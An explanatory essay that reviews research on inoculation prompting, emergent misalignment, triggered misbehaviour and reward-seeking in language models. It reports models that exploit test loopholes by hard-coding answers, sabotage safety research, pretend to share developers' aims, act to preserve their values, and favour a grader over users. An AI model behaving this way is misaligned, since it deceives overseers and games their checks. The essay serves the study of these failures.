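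Researchers rewrote correct answers to arithmetic problems in capitalized Spanish. A model trained on these learned both habits. When the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish by using the training prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and then asked for concise answers. The model inoculated against Spanish gave English answers in capitals 75% of the time, and the one inoculated against capitals gave lower-case Spanish answers 96% of the time. Without inoculation, the figures were 2% and 0%. The training answers were the same in all three cases. Without the request to be concise, the share of English answers in capitals fell from 75% to 35%.

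Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the probability of a Spanish answer is

P(Spanish) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c))

where b is the model's general tendency to speak Spanish and c is the effect of the instruction, which counts only when the instruction is present. Let b start at −4 and c at 5. Without the instruction, the probability starts at 2%. Training it up to 99% means raising b to about 4.6, and the model will then speak Spanish to everyone. With the instruction, the probability already starts at 73%. The sum b + c has to rise only from 1 to 4.6, and gradient training divides the increase equally between the two. So b ends at about −2.2, and once the instruction is gone the model speaks Spanish about 10% of the time. Blocking in animals works in a similar way.

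The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at minor tasks, and on harmless but odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, but without the prompt the models still wrote insecure code, cheated at minor tasks or expressed odd tastes. For insecure code, a similar prompt with no mention of flawed code did not help.

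Another experiment shows that a prompt's effect can depend on what the model has already learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers alone. The model began to speak German as Bob too if the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", but it kept speaking Spanish as Bob if the prompt was "You are Alice". When they skipped the first stage but used the same German answers and Alice prompt, German did spread to Bob.

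Meaning doesn't explain every result, however. A model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model that had been told to love owls. Tan and colleagues found that a training prompt about hating owls prevented this, while one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prompt expressed.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on smaller models in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that cheated by returning the answer a visible test expected. When the training prompt asked for code that works only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the prompt. In another, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which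 every review that mentioned ambience was favourable. Including an instruction to rate such reviews higher during training made the model rely less on ambience afterwards.

Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The formula predicts this, because a larger c reduces how much b must contribute. But the prompts still worked even though none of them got the untrained Qwen model to cheat, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. The method is also sensitive to wording. For stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

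### When the reward is exactly the same

These experiments used supervised training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a program gives the same code the same score regardless of the prompt. The researchers trained models on programming tasks whose tests had loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to exploit the loopholes and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. When a system prompt presented exploiting the tests as acceptable, the models still exploited them, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

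Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt included hints that the model could pass them by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. In most runs, the model was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end. They then scored the models on the average of ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose training prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated too, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

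The result may not hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that a team at the UK AI Security Institute tested other models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

They also tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning, without using a special prompt during that training. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's responses then favored the practice, even in debates against it, and were more approving of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

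In a second experiment, the documents linked exploiting tests with consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. The untrained model had no such association. After learning to cheat, the model that had read these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new link between traits but don't easily break an existing one. They tested one model and used far less text than a model reads in its first stage of training, so they can't say whether more documents would have worked. Still, in these experiments, what the model said about an act poorly predicted what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

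### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A model that behaves well on ordinary questions may have learned to misbehave only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding details from the training data to the questions. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated misaligned.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1% (teaching materials) |
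| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions (fish or the sea) |
| GPT-4o on ordinary chat with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% (an answer laid out as code) |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0 | 0.41% (an answer laid out as code) |

So the request for teaching material did not remove the broader lesson in GPT-4.1, although in GPT-4o the same cue brought out misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. Similarly, training in a round room did not remove the mat robot's habit of seeking corners.

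Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 answers used an unusual format. When a question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained other copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

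Repeating an inoculation prompt after training can bring out misaligned answers, but it did so less often when the model was trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the training prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Similar or opposite prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. The problem also varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers in 721. Inoculating earlier in training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned an invented word that marked unsafe conduct, and prompts containing the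 word made them misbehave more, often even when the prompt negated it.

### Correct answers that taught cheating

In the opposite case, a model trains only on honest answers and still learns to cheat. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, working with Alex Turner, describe an example in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test, with a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong ones. It wrote such code in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded every program that cheated and checked the rest, partly by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

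They then trained the model on these honest solutions without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more than before training, and nearly as much as a model trained in the usual way only on cheating solutions. When they kept the system prompt during training, the same solutions reduced cheating.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the training examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning identified the error and discussed writing special code to get around it, but the model then wrote a correct program. With the prompt removed, nothing in the conversation called for this focus on the tests, so training made it part of how the model approached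 such problems.

The labels were perfect only for the final programs. The training signal was the loss on the whole reply, including the reasoning, so the model was also trained to think about passing tests. Several commenters on the post asked what would happen if the model were trained on the programs alone, a test that would show whether the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable.

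Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. A model that already thinks about cheating learns little from the reasoning and more from the honest answers that follow it. The researchers found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why current leading models cheat.

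### Improvement from random rewards

A reward can even improve a model's answers without indicating which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues (2025) with first showing that random or wrong rewards could make Qwen2.5-Math much more accurate at mathematics. The same rewards generally did not help models from other families.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One gives a point based on a coin toss. Another gives a point for every wrong answer and none for a right one. The third uses questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong and gives a point for that answer.

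One explanation is contamination. If Qwen's earlier training data included the test questions and their answers, almost any training that made it rely on memory could raise its score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that contamination makes such results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what a test of contamination would have to show.

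The other explanation is a bias in the training algorithm. Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer, so their effects should cancel out on average. But the usual algorithm limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, after which lucky tosses no longer raise it but unlucky ones still lower it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, so lucky tosses can keep raising it. Both tokens also have a lower limit, at 0.08 and 0.72, below which unlucky tosses no longer lower them. Random rewards can therefore make a model more likely to do what it already usually does.

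*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that this kind of training mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are. As with confidence and majority-vote training, this change helps only if the model's most likely answers tend to be right. That could explain why the training helped a model already trained extensively in mathematics, but it less easily explains why rewarding wrong answers would help.

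*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This suggests the model hadn't already seen those problems, but it could still have seen the test questions. Memorisation and a stronger preference for likely answers are compatible explanations, because a model that sticks more closely to its most likely answers will also reproduce memorised ones more reliably. Either way, the model's ability to answer correctly came from its earlier training and not from the reward.

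### What consistent reward does settle

The reward had a much stronger effect on behavior that the models often tried and that always earned it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, hints in the prompt led the model to try exploits, and every successful exploit earned reward. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but fixing the loopholes did, because cheating then no longer earned reward.

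Both conditions are necessary. In some runs, the model never learned to use the available loopholes. When rewards were random, neither condition held for any particular answer, so the model's starting tendencies had more influence. This fits Mallen's behavioral selection model, in which such tendencies act as a prior.

A model's aims may not change even when its behavior fits the reward perfectly, since researchers have found that models sometimes act to preserve their existing values during training.

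### Whether recent models seek reward

A model that aims to do what its developers want and a model that aims for a high score behave the same way as long as the score rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that users prefer another, while the other copy learns the reverse. They measure how often each copy uses the first style. If R is that rate, the gap is

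R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. Describing only the grader's preference would not work, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

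They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest, then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

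The coding tests are evidence against the explanation that a late version simply absorbs documents better than an early one. Across 14 of these tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while comparisons that left out the grader changed little. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in that model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

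Jose and Stastny's results give some reason for caution about changing beliefs through invented documents. But they found that such beliefs failed to control what a model learned later, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour right after training on the documents, before any further training. A bigger limitation is that the o3 versions were not the released product. The results show what this training can produce when nothing else corrects it, but they don't measure how often o3 users will encounter such behaviour.

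Højmark and colleagues review evidence from other recent models, though it is less direct. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader might check and adjusted its answers to suit. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In August 2026 METR also reported that agents in an OpenAI test seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the scorer worked.

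A fixed habit of cheating doesn't explain these findings, because the late o3 version changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. But the findings don't show reward optimisation in Turner's sense either, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide what it does, whatever its reason for caring. A model could break the promise 87% of the time whether its goal was approval itself or avoiding retraining.
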